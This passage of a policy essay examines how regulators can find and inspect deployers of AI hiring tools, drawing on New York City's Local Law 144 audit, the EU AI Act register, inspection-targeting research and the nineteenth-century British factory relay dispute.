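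### The state audit of December 2025

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, examined how the city agency enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called its enforcement "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper.

The agency had waited for complaints, and hardly any came. It received two in the whole period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), a local news report. The auditors made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, to see what happened to people who tried to complain. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the agency. The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,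 NYC Promises Improvements*. (They work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law.)

Better call handling would help, but the main problem is that most rejected applicants learn that software assessed them only if the employer sends the required notice. An employer that wrongly considers itself exempt sends no notice, so most of its rejected applicants do not know they have grounds to complain.

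The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. When the auditors reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality and independence of the companies' audits, the data and the way companies had posted results. If all 17 were real and included the agency's one, the agency had caught about 6% of them. The true rate may be higher, because nobody has fully investigated the 17.

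All 32 companies had already published an audit. Their names came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group. The comparison therefore measures how well city officials checked published audits, and does not cover the much larger group of employers that had published nothing.

A lack of expertise and money explains part of this. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that the agency she then led was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues". She said it had received no new resources for the law and was taking an "education-first approach". But the auditors found that the agency had made little use of technical help available from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation.

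In its reply, the agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violators without complaints. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, though it had looked mainly at employers with published audits.

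Sources disagree on whether the agency may search for violators on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no such investigative powers, while the state auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. The law's text does not require a complaint before enforcement, but it also does not give the agency a right to enter an office or test software. According to the law firm WilmerHale's alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the commissioner can issue subpoenas, though the alert discusses this power mainly in connection with consumer cases.

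Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner of the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection in early 2026. By November, WilmerHale was warning companies to expect more aggressive enforcement because the agency had gained money, staff and a research and analytics division. Still, the agency does not appear to have announced any fine under Local Law 144. Its public page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, tells people how to complain but lists neither employers nor audits. A council bill introduced in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside the agency with its own complaint portal, but the office would still depend on applicants knowing that software had assessed them.

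### Making organisations register

One remedy is to stop employers from deciding whether the law covers them. Wright and colleagues propose applying the law to any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. Illinois has moved in this direction. Since January 2026, its employers have had to tell employees when they use AI for specified employment purposes, and the state's definition of AI includes generative systems, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, applies only where a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in a decision, so employers there will still be able to argue that they are exempt. A broad definition settles more cases in advance, but it also increases the number of employers to supervise, and the authority still has to identify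 them.

Compulsory registration would give the authority the names of those the rules cover. In 1844, Parliament required the occupiers of new factories to notify the inspector. The EU AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, run by the European Commission and mostly open to the public. Developers must enter most stand-alone high-risk systems before selling them, stating each system's purpose and the countries where it is available. Public bodies must also register their use of such systems.

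Private deployers generally do not have to register. The database will show a Spanish official that a CV-sorting program is on sale in Spain, but not which Spanish employers bought it. It will therefore be much more useful for supervising developers than for finding deployers.

As adopted in 2024, the Act also required a developer to register if it judged its system exempt even though the system's purpose was on the high-risk list. New York's law has no equivalent. Registration gives officials a written claim that they can check and compare with rival developers' claims about similar products. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how fully or honestly developers will register.

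New York City's inventory of its own AI shows how hard it is to compile a complete list, even when the government controls the organisations on it. Since 2022, Local Law 35 has required every city agency to report each year on the algorithmic tools it uses to make or support decisions that affect the public. The 2025 list has 86 tools at 19 agencies, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026).

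The State Comptroller criticised New York City's oversight of its own AI in 2023, and his office checked again in 2026. As of April, the city still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). In response, a city spokesperson pointed to the record number of tools on the latest list. But without an independent check, nobody can tell whether the number rose because agencies bought more tools or because they finally reported old ones.

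New York also had advantages that a regulator of private firms would lack. The city pays for its agencies' software and can give the agencies orders. A private employer has more reason than a city agency to leave a tool off the list, because registering it may bring costs, inspections and lawsuits. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will assess the agencies' tools, was due by June 2026. The city had budgeted for six posts but announced little else about the office by the end of the summer.

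### False declarations, cost and secrecy

An authority can estimate how many deployers have failed to register by inspecting a random sample of organisations that are not on its register. It can draw the sample from tax offices' records of employers, so it does not need a list of AI users. Suppose a country has 100,000 employers above a certain size, of which 40,000 have registered an AI tool and 60,000 have not. Inspectors visit 200 of the 60,000, chosen at random, and find that 30 of them (15%) use a tool they should have registered. The margin of error is about five percentage points, so between 6,000 and 12,000 employers are missing from the register.

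Those visits would take a fifth of the annual capacity of the hypothetical agency with 20 inspectors. They would do little to deter an unregistered employer, whose chance of a visit would be only one in 300. But the agency would learn whether its register was nearly complete or badly misleading, which New York City cannot currently say about employers' use of hiring tools.

The work of registration falls mostly on the organisations that register. If 50,000 deployers each spend an hour a year on each of three tools, they spend 150,000 hours, more than four times the working hours of the agency's 20 inspectors. A yes-or-no question on an annual tax or payroll return would take much less time. It would reach employers that had never heard of the law, and a firm that answered falsely could no longer claim that it had overlooked the duty. Officials could then request details from those that answered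 yes. The question would have to describe the tool in plain terms, such as software that scores or ranks applicants, because asking whether the law applied would again leave employers to decide that for themselves.

A more difficult objection is that a public register naming each employer's screening software could help applicants game the software and help hackers choose a target. The EU keeps entries about police, migration and border systems in a non-public part of its database. Employers might also declare more if only the regulator saw their entries. But then outsiders could not check the entries, and in New York outsiders did much of the checking. The city agency's own review of 32 companies began with researchers' lists. One compromise would be to publish the employer's name and the tool's purpose, and keep technical details confidential.

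### Tracing deployers through other records

Most employers lease their screening tools from vendors, so a vendor's customer list could identify many deployers at once. New York City has authority over employers within its borders but not over vendors based elsewhere. National authorities in the EU are better placed, since they can demand documents from developers. But a customer list doesn't show whether a customer has switched on the scoring function or how much weight recruiters give the score. It also omits employers that build their own tools and those whose managers paste CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for a ranking.

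The auditors' client lists would be another useful source. Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 auditors behind the reports they found, and three of them produced more than half of those reports. With the legal power to do so, the city agency could ask about a dozen firms for their clients' names and compare them with the published audits. That would reveal employers that had paid for an audit but not published it, though not employers that had never commissioned one.

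Software can also search job adverts and company websites, but New York's rules make this harder than necessary. Employers may put the notice on a website, in a job advert or in an email, and they publish audits in many different formats. Only 31% of the documents that Wright's students flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to the enforcement agency for publication in one place. They also recommend a standard web address and a machine-readable format. A program could then check every known employer in the city within hours, but it would find only those that accepted that the law applied to them.

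Other employers leave indirect evidence that they use hiring tools. An application form may sit on a vendor's website, a job advert for a recruiter may ask for experience with a particular program, or a vendor may name a client in its marketing. The state auditors also searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for the names of companies that might use or sell hiring tools. Such evidence is a reason to ask an employer questions, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law.

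An authority can also use two incomplete lists to estimate how many deployers it has missed, by a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose vendors name 400 employers, a web search finds 300, and 60 employers are on both lists. The vendors' list contains 60 of the 300 employers that the search found, or a fifth. If it also contains a fifth of all deployers, the total is about 2,000. The method assumes that being on one list does not make an employer more likely to be on the other. Large companies are probably easier to find both ways, in which case the true total is higher than 2,000.

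### Registering models, agents or users

Some registers would list AI models, the agents built on them or the people who use them, instead of the organisations that deploy them. A register of advanced models is the easiest to keep, because few companies build them. The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has met, or will meet, the threshold of 10^25 training operations. A register of models would be most valuable alongside a register of deployers. If the Commission discovered a dangerous fault in a model, it could then warn every organisation whose product depended on it. But once a developer releases a model for public download, people can copy and alter it without telling anyone, and no central list will keep up with the copies.

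Someone harmed by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as sending messages or buying goods with little supervision, needs to know who is responsible for it. It would be better to register the companies that run agents, and require each agent to carry its company's identifier, than to register every agent. One company may start thousands of agents in a day and shut most of them down within minutes, so a list of individual agents would always be out of date. A fraudster could leave the identifier off, so the system would work only if banks, shops and other websites refused to deal with agents that lacked a valid one.

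Registering users makes the most sense for a few dangerous capabilities. A developer could verify a customer's identity before giving access to advanced help with biology or hacking, as a bank does before it opens an account. Applying the same requirement to everyone would create a record of what very large numbers of people ask AI systems, most of it useless to a regulator. It would also do little to help enforce hiring rules, because a firm's account with a model developer shows that somebody there uses a chatbot, but not whether they use it to rank job applicants.

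## Choosing whom to inspect

Once an authority has a list of deployers, even an incomplete one, it must decide which of them to visit. It can draw names at random, go where it predicts the most harm, or return to firms it has caught before. The hypothetical agency with 20 inspectors can visit 1,000 of its 50,000 deployers a year, so whichever method it uses, it will not visit at least 98% of them that year. The right choice depends on the agency's goal. A random draw is the best way to estimate how many deployers break the law, but it does little to stop them from breaking it.

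### What a random sample can measure

Suppose the agency inspects 400 deployers drawn at random and finds violations at 120 of them, or 30%. The share among all its deployers is then probably within five percentage points of that figure. The margin of error is widest when half of all deployers break the rules, and even then it is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 4.9 points. (The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. If the agency repeated the exercise many times, about 95 samples in 100 would fall within the margin.)

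The total number of deployers hardly affects the margin of error, because the formula contains only the size of the sample. If the sample covers a large share of deployers, a small correction reduces the margin. With 5,000 deployers the margin falls to 4.7 points, and with 50,000 it barely changes. A large country therefore needs about as many visits as a small one to measure compliance equally well.

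A similar calculation applies when an inspector tests a system and finds nothing wrong. If a hiring tool mishandles 1% of applications, the chance that 300 randomly chosen applications include no errors is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. So after 300 clean cases, an inspector can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. At that confidence level, the highest plausible error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean cases, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases.

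Deterrence requires many more visits than measurement because it depends on each deployer's chance of being visited. The 400 visits take 40% of the agency's year and give a good estimate of the violation rate, but each deployer has only a 0.8% chance of being visited. If the number of deployers doubled, the same 400 visits would give just as good an estimate, but that chance would fall to 0.4%.

An authority that never measures compliance can badly misjudge it, because regulators usually record a firm as compliant unless they have shown otherwise. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a review of enforcement research, cites a 1979 estimate by the US General Accounting Office that only 3% of the pollution sources officially classed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.

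Random selection does not correct for violations that inspectors miss. If inspectors find only half of violations and catch 15% of the deployers in the sample, about 30% of deployers are breaking the rules. The agency could estimate how many violations inspectors miss by sending a more skilled team back to some of the same deployers. Estimates also become less precise when the agency divides the sample. If the 400 visits cover five industries equally, the margin of error for each industry is about 11 percentage points. If the agency repeats the survey a year later, a change of less than seven points in the overall rate could be due to chance.

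### Harrington's list of past offenders

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why many American firms obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. If firms had only compared the expected penalty with the cost of complying, most should have broken the rules. Harrington showed that a regulator whose fines are capped can get more compliance from those fines by taking each firm's record into account.

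*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes a model in which the regulator divides firms into two groups and inspects one much more often than the other. A firm caught breaking the rules in the rarely inspected group moves to the heavily inspected one. If it then passes an inspection, it has a chance of moving back. The model assumes that an inspection always reveals whether a firm complies.

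Suppose the law caps the fine at €20,000 and every deployer would save €10,000 a year by breaking the rules. If the hypothetical agency spread its 1,000 visits evenly, the expected fine would be €400 a year, and a deployer that considered only money would break them. The agency could instead put 2,000 deployers on a list and give them 600 of the visits.

| | Listed deployers | Unlisted deployers |
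|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,000 | 48,000 |
| Inspections a year | 600 | 400 |
| Chance of inspection in a year | 30% | 0.8% |
| Average time between inspections | 3.3 years | 120 years |
| Expected fine for a year of violation | €6,000 | €167 |

Even for a listed deployer, the expected fine is less than the €10,000 saving. But a listed deployer must also consider how long it will stay on the list. Suppose the agency releases two-thirds of the listed deployers that pass an inspection. If all listed deployers comply, 400 leave the list each year. The agency also catches 400 violators a year among the unlisted, so the list stays the same length.

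If a euro next year is valued at 90 cents today, a deployer that always breaks the rules expects to pay about €54,000 more in fines over the years if it starts on the list than if it starts off it. Complying for a year gives a listed deployer a 20% chance of release (the 30% chance of an inspection multiplied by two-thirds), which is worth about €9,800 today. Complying also avoids an expected fine of €6,000, so the deployer has reason to comply as long as compliance costs less than about €15,800 a year.

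Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, derives the condition in a general form. For Harrington's scheme with the same fine F in both groups, a listed deployer complies if

g ≤ p₂F + d × u × p₂ × (p₂F − p₁F) / (1 − d × (1 − p₁)).

Here g is the yearly gain from violating, p₁ is the chance of inspection for a deployer off the list, p₂ is the chance for one on it, u is the chance that a clean inspection leads to release from the list, and d is the value today of €1 next year. The first term is the ordinary expected fine. The second, which economists call leverage, is the value of the chance to get off the list.

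The list does much less to influence the 48,000 deployers that are not on it. An unlisted violator that the agency catches must pay the fine and start to comply. But compliance costs the same on the list as off it, so the fine is the only penalty for not having complied earlier. An unlisted deployer will therefore comply only if compliance costs less than the expected fine of €167. At any one time the agency gets compliance from the 2,000 listed deployers, or 4% of the total, compared with none if it spread its visits evenly. Friesen shows that a list has no advantage over even inspection if the goal is for every firm to comply all the time.

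Being listed would deter other deployers more if it led to bad publicity or lost contracts. Still, with a 0.8% chance of a visit, the total loss from being caught would have to reach about €1.2 million to outweigh a saving of €10,000 a year.

The scheme can also fail for deployers on the list. If only one clean inspection in ten led to release, the most a listed deployer would spend on compliance would fall from €15,800 to about €7,500, and those that could save €10,000 by violating would do so. Deployers that save very large amounts by violating never comply, so they stay on the list, gradually fill it and use up its inspections. The regulator also has to know roughly what compliance costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that Harrington's results may not hold when firms differ and the regulator does not know their costs, which will usually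 be the case with new AI rules.

Missed violations do even more damage. If inspectors overlook half of them, the €15,800 falls to about €4,400, because fines become rarer and a violator may pass an inspection by luck and earn release. Making half as many visits but finding every violation at each one would leave the figure higher, at about €5,500. Heyes gives similar advice based on a different model, in which firms can spend money to make themselves harder to inspect, for instance by adding clean areas to a plant for show. Firms gain more from such spending when inspections are more frequent and less when they are more thorough.

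### Evidence on escalating scrutiny

Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students at Purdue University, who each decided 61 times whether to comply. Students in one group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars, while those in the other faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. The most useful comparison is between two versions of the experiment in which compliance cost 200, more than the expected fine of 150 in the heavily inspected group.

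When a clean inspection gave a 90% chance of release from the heavily inspected group, the model predicted no violations, but students violated 37% of the time. When the chance was 10%, the model predicted that they would always violate, but they violated only 49% of the time. The prospect of release therefore affected them, but much less than the model predicted. In the lightly inspected group, they behaved more as predicted, violating between 73% and 93% of the time in every version where violation paid. Cason and Gangadharan attribute the gap to ordinary errors of judgement, which were more common when a mistake cost less.

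Real firms also respond to escalating scrutiny. The US Environmental Protection Agency fines repeat offenders against air pollution rules more heavily and designates some as high priority violators. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated that pollution damage would rise by 164% if the agency stopped treating repeat offenders differently and kept fines constant. Without that escalation, fines would have to rise by 519% to hold damage constant. These estimates come from a model of how plants decide to invest in cleaner equipment, so, unlike experimental results, they depend on the model's assumptions.

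Firms may also comply under weak penalties because the agency tolerates violations in some matters in return for more compliance in others, as *Regulatory dealing* describes. Leonard Horner's habit of settling minor offences with a promise looks like such a bargain. Both explanations can be true of the same regulator.

Friesen found a way to run a list with fewer inspections. The regulator never inspects unlisted firms. It moves firms onto the list at random and releases them only after they pass an inspection. Under the same assumptions as before, the hypothetical agency could keep up to 5,000 deployers compliant this way, compared with at most about 2,700 under Harrington's rule.

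But the other 45,000 would know that they were safe until the next draw, and a firm listed by lottery might object that it had done nothing wrong. Friesen's rule also stops working when the authority wants a high rate of compliance or when compliance is expensive. The agency would also learn nothing about unlisted deployers. Under Harrington's rule, it makes 400 visits to unlisted deployers, and if it picks them at random, it can also use the results to estimate the violation rate among the 48,000 to within five points.

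### Random safety inspections in the United States

A list works through the threat of a visit, but the visit itself may also change the firm. Ordinary records are a poor guide to this effect because inspectors tend to go to the most dangerous workplaces, which would have had more injuries than others anyway. Selecting workplaces for inspection at random removes this problem.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%, according to the researchers' later summary in The Regulatory Review, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*. Levine (2012) told a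 congressional committee that the team had found no reduction in sales, credit ratings, employment or wages.

The same researchers then studied a larger programme run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety. Each year OSHA surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary target list and about 7,000 more on a secondary list. When a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, software chose a random subset. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compared the workplaces chosen for inspection with others that had similar injury records but were not chosen. It found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

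That figure is probably at the high end. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, reports the analysis the team had planned in advance. Workplaces chosen by lottery for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years. Since only about 80% of them were visited, the estimated effect of a visit was a reduction of about 4%, or 0.8 injuries. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if inspections did nothing, so the foundation called the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. Part of the gap between 4% and 9% arises because inspectors later visited many of the workplaces that had not been chosen, and only the 9% estimate adjusts for this.

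The visits look worthwhile even at the lower estimate. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, and Johnson and colleagues put the cost of one serious injury to employers, workers and society at about $53,500. OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so the effect came from the visits themselves. If OSHA had announced the list and how to get off it, some firms might have acted before an inspector came, as in Harrington's model.

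An employer that prevents injuries saves money on compensation claims and lost working days, so it has its own reasons to act on an inspector's findings. A bank whose software wrongly rejects good applicants bears little of the harm and may never notice it. Inspections of AI deployers may therefore achieve less than workplace safety inspections unless a penalty follows.

### Choosing by predicted risk

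OSHA based its lists on past injury rates, which were old by the time it used them. The 2008 list, for example, used injuries from 2006. A workplace can also have a high injury rate in one year by chance. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to test other ways to choose which workplaces to inspect, with data on each workplace's size, industry, location, earlier inspections and several years of injuries.

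The researchers estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of visits if it had inspected the workplaces where inspections would reduce injuries most. Inspecting those where the model predicted the most injuries would have worked nearly as well. Over the ten years studied, better targeting could have spared up to 16,000 workers an injury. Nobody has tried these rules in the field, but they performed about as well when the researchers trained them only on data from earlier years, as OSHA would have had to do.

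*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a separate experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at one group of industrial plants. The extra visits had to be random, so inspectors could not choose where to make them. The plants' compliance improved only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors had chosen themselves.

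When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they concentrated heavily on a few. Half of all plants received less than one visit a year, while those expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimated that visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted most, so better monitoring would have improved its choices further.

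OSHA's random visits achieved more than those in Gujarat, probably because OSHA chose only among workplaces that already had high injury rates. An agency can likewise identify a high-risk group first and then select firms within it at random. Firms in the group cannot predict which of them will be visited, and the agency can later compare visited and unvisited firms to learn whether its inspections work.

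### Algorithms that pick targets

Several American agencies already use software to choose whom to investigate. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report for a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, describes two tools at the Securities and Exchange Commission. One looks for suspicious company filings, and the other looks for insider trading by comparing traders who made money with those who lost it. The Environmental Protection Agency and the University of Chicago built a trial system to choose which sites to inspect under a hazardous waste law. It improved the detection of violations by 47%.

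These systems depend on records of earlier enforcement, so they can repeat an agency's old habits. Suppose an AI regulator spends its first two years visiting banks because banks are easy to find. A program trained on those visits will have many examples of banks that broke the rules and none of warehouses that did. It will probably send inspectors to more banks, and their findings will seem to confirm that banks are the problem. Karanicolas also warns that old data may not help much against offenders who keep changing their methods.

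Relying on self-reported data can also misdirect inspections. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that OSHA's reliance on injury rates sent inspectors to many firms that obeyed the rules while missing dangerous firms that reported inaccurately or had not yet had a serious accident. OSHA had some safeguards. It checked a random sample of reports against employers' injury logs, with large fines for errors, and found little misreporting. Each year it also added to its target list some workplaces that had not answered the survey or had reported very few injuries. An AI regulator could likewise occasionally inspect deployers that report unusually few problems.

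Firms may also learn how to avoid being selected. Karanicolas suggests that a contractor or an official could sell knowledge of which traits a targeting tool uses to select firms. Programmers can make a tool harder to exploit by adding complexity or randomness, but inspectors then have more trouble explaining to a firm why they chose it. A simpler protection is to choose a fixed share of visits by lottery instead of with the tool. Even a firm that knows exactly how the tool works cannot lower its chance of a random visit. These visits also give the tool examples of firms it would not have selected.

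What the tool predicts also matters. A tool designed to find as many violations as possible might prioritise small employers that forgot to post a notice over a large one whose software wrongly rejects thousands of people. Johnson and colleagues avoided this by predicting injuries, the harm the inspections exist to prevent.

### When there is little data on harm

No AI regulator has records comparable to OSHA's. American employers must log work-related injuries, and the model of Johnson and colleagues accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in serious injuries among workplaces it had not been trained on. New York City received two complaints about hiring tools in two years, which is too few to base predictions on.

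Deployers' past records are not much help at first either, because the agency will have caught few violators. Suppose 30% of deployers violate the rules and inspectors detect half of the violations. If the hypothetical agency made all 1,000 of its visits at random, it would catch 150 violators a year and need about 13 years to fill a list of 2,000. It could build the list sooner by starting with firms that courts or privacy regulators had already penalised for related offences, such as discrimination in hiring.

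Until better data exists, the agency can choose whom to inspect by how much harm a failure would do. An employer that screens 100,000 applicants a year deserves more attention than one that screens 200, even if both are equally likely to break the rules. The agency can learn these numbers without data on past harm. The weakness is that inspectors would rarely visit small deployers, which may have no lawyers or technical staff.

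Random visits can gradually fill the gap. If inspectors find 60 violators in 400 visits, that is too few to train a model with dozens of variables, but enough to compare large groups. Suppose 200 of the deployers visited use one type of tool and 200 use another, and inspectors find violations at 10% of the first group and 20% of the second. The margin of error on the difference is about seven points, so the difference is probably real, and the agency can send more inspectors to the second group the following year.

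Hundreds of employers may use the same program from the same vendor, so a scoring error in a widely sold program probably affects many of them. One careful inspection can therefore identify many more deployers to check. Mill inspectors lacked this advantage, because an unfenced machine in one mill was little evidence about the mill next door. Finding a violation by the employer itself, such as a failure to notify applicants, doesn't help identify other deployers in this way.

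An authority that visits every frontier developer each year cannot use Harrington's usual threat of a higher chance of inspection, because the companies already expect to be inspected. It could instead threaten a longer and deeper examination, or inspectors who stay on site.

### Sampling logged decisions

When inspectors reach a deployer, they must also choose which of its decisions to review. An employer may have screened 20,000 applicants in a year. An inspector who reviews 300 of those cases at random and finds no errors can conclude that the error rate is probably below 1%, although that could still mean almost 200 wrongly treated people. The inspector must draw the sample, because a deployer asked for 300 typical cases could pick its best ones. The deployer's log of decisions must also be complete. Inspectors can check this by searching the log for a few people known from other sources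 to have applied.

Sampling decisions can show a lower rate of violation than counting the deployers that break the rules. Heyes reports a well-known American study which estimated that 65% of industrial sources broke air pollution limits, but that they were in violation only 11% of the time. A regulator of AI could similarly find that most deployers make some unlawful decisions, even though most decisions are lawful. It needs both rates to know whether to look for a few bad deployers or a fault common to nearly all of them.

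A sample of 300 is too small for some questions. If it contains 150 men and 150 women, the margin of error on the difference between their selection rates can be as large as 11 points, so a serious bias could go unnoticed. Software can instead compare the rates across all 20,000 records with almost no extra work. Inspectors need samples mainly for questions a person has to judge case by case, such as whether a recruiter considered an application or just accepted the score.

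Logs also let inspectors look backwards. Cason and Gangadharan describe an earlier experiment on taxes, in which people complied less when getting caught led to audits of future years than when it led to audits of past years. Someone who faces only future audits can cheat until the first inspection and then behave well while the extra scrutiny lasts. Environmental inspectors usually cannot check last year's emissions, but an AI inspector can check last year's decisions if the deployer has kept the logs. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If a deployer deletes them then, an inspector who visits every few years will see only a small part of what happened since the last visit.

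Random samples are least useful for rare and severe failures. Showing that a failure occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases with no failure, and even a rate of one in 10,000 would be far too high for a frontier model that might help someone build a weapon. A random sample of ordinary conversations is also poor evidence of how a model responds to an attacker, who can rephrase a request until the model complies. Evaluators have to search for such failures deliberately, and because their attempts are not a random sample, a hundred unsuccessful attacks do not show that the failure rate is below 3%.

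## Writing rules and tests that a short inspection can check

An inspector sees a firm for a few hours, but many rules govern what the firm does over days or months. If a firm that breaks a rule looks the same during those hours as a firm that obeys it, the detection rate is zero, and neither more visits nor larger fines will help. The wording of the rule largely determines whether the two look different. British factory inspectors discovered this in a dispute over working hours that ran until 1853.

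### How relays hid overwork

The 1833 Act limited how long children and young people could work in a day, but owners could choose which hours they worked between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night. An owner could split the workers into groups and send each group out of the mill at a different time, known as working by relays. So an inspector who found a girl at a machine could not tell how long she had already worked that day.

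Parliament tried to end the practice in 1844. Section 26 of that year's Act counted the hours of every protected worker (children, young people under 18 and, from 1844, women) from the moment the first child or young person started work in the mill that morning. If one boy started at six, a woman who arrived at nine was also counted as starting at six. The inspectors believed that this ruled out relays.

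The wording mattered more after 1847, when Parliament cut the working day of women and young people to ten hours, fully effective from May 1848, but kept the fifteen-hour span. Men's hours had no limit, but men needed helpers to run the machines, so some owners who wanted a longer day went back to relays. By 1849, according to *A History of Factory Legislation*, 114 mills in Leonard Horner's Lancashire district were using relays. Hansard's *Factories Bill* includes his account of one mill where 213 of the 335 women and young people started at six in the morning and were still at work at half past seven in the evening. During the day, the owner sent some of them out from 11 to 1, some from 2 to 4 and others at other times.

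The government's lawyers agreed with the inspectors that relays were illegal, but many magistrates thought section 26 too loosely worded and refused to convict. Lord Ashley, who led the campaign for shorter hours in Parliament, complained in Hansard's *House of Commons* that magistrates in Bradford and Manchester took different views. In August 1848 the Home Secretary advised the inspectors not to prosecute over relays unless they had reason to believe that young people had worked too long. But relays concealed how long anyone had worked. Owners who kept to ten hours complained that they could not compete with those who did not.

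Horner took a test case to the Court of Exchequer, one of the higher courts, and lost early in 1850. The judge, Baron Parke, strongly suspected that Parliament had meant to ban relays. But he held that a court could not punish an owner unless the Act plainly forbade what the owner had done.

Parliament then changed the rule. Under the Act of 1850, women and young people could work only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. or between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals and a 2 p.m. finish on Saturdays. An inspector could check these hours, but in exchange the working week rose from 58 hours to 60. Some campaigners called Ashley a traitor for agreeing to this.

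The 1850 Act left out children, after an amendment to include them failed by one vote. Inspectors soon counted 257 mills where 3,742 children kept helping the men after the women and young people had gone home. In 1853 Parliament extended the same twelve-hour limits to children.

### What one visit could prove

A simplified example shows how much the change helped. Suppose an owner wants a girl called Ann to work two extra hours a day.

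| | Relay roster | Common hours |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit | Ten hours' work between 5.30 a.m. and 8.30 p.m. | Ten and a half hours' work between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. |
| Ann's official day | 6 a.m. to 7.30 p.m., with 1½ hours for meals and two hours out of the mill (9–11, 11–1, 2–4 or 4–6) | 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., with 1½ hours for meals |
| How the owner gains two hours | Keeps her at work during her time out | Keeps her at work until 8 p.m. |
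| What an inspector must see | Ann at work in all four of the possible periods on the same day | Any protected worker at a machine after 6 p.m. |

Under the relay roster, an inspector cannot prove a breach from a single short visit, because Ann could lawfully be at work when the inspector sees her. The inspector would have to come back three times that day and recognise her among hundreds of others. The manager of one of the largest mills in Manchester told Horner that, with relays, he could defy twenty inspectors. Under common hours, an inspector who walks in at half past six needs to know only that the person at the machine is a woman or under 18 to prove a breach.

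Even then, owners could contest a case in which a worker was found in the mill after hours. The law treated anyone found there as employed "unless the contrary shall be proved". Owners learned to prove the contrary by posting lookouts and stopping the steam engine when an inspector came into view, so that he found people standing in the mill but nobody working. Horner suspected that servants at inns and railway stations also passed on warnings.

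Owners gained their extra time by starting a few minutes early, finishing a few minutes late and trimming both ends of the meal breaks. Inspectors called this "nibbling" and estimated that it could add a month's work to the year. That is roughly 50 minutes a day, or eight or nine minutes at each of the six points in the day when work started or stopped.

Many campaigners for shorter hours wanted a rule that was even easier to check. In 1853 John Cobbett, the MP for Oldham, proposed that the engine should stop at half past five, so that running it after that time would be an offence whoever was in the building. This would also have limited the hours of adult men, which Parliament would not accept. Cobbett withdrew the bill, and in 1855 the Commons refused by eight votes to let him introduce another.

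In a debate recorded in Hansard, MPs disagreed about how well the 1850 Act was working. The former Home Secretary Sir George Grey claimed that at least nineteen in twenty owners obeyed it, while his opponents read out the inspectors' complaints of systematic violation. Both sides could have been right, because evasion was concentrated in a few places. Horner reported that most mills in his district stopped at six, but that twelve-hour working was almost the general rule in Oldham, Ashton and several neighbouring towns.

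### The cost of simple rules

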